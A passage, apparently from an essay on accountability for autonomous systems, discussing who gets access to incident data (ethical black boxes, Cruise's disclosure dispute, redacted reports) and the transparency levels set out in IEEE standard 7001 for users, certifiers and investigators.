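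Even when data are recorded, not everyone gets to see them. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues describe the ethical black box as a source for a wider investigation after an incident, so its data would mainly reach investigators rather than the person standing next to the robot. A company may also withhold what it knows. Cruise said that California suspended its driverless permits partly over the state's claim that the company had failed to disclose, at a meeting the morning after the incident, that its taxi had dragged the woman. Koopman (2024) notes that the public version of Exponent's analysis is redacted. METR's agreement with OpenAI let OpenAI remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

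Winfield helped to write standard 7001 of the engineering association IEEE, on the transparency of autonomous systems. It sets out levels of transparency for five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Investigators need detailed logs, which an ethical black box could supply. Users need information they can understand without training in robotics, and the lowest levels for them involve documentation such as a manual.

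At higher levels, a user can ask the system why it just did something, or what it would do in a situation she describes. The passenger in the merging car needs an answer to the second kind of question. She could ask what the car will do if the gap is short and a cyclist is in the next lane, and a safety certifier could check the answer by staging that scene on a test track. But an accurate answer about a cyclist the car has detected would still not tell her whether the car will detect the next one.
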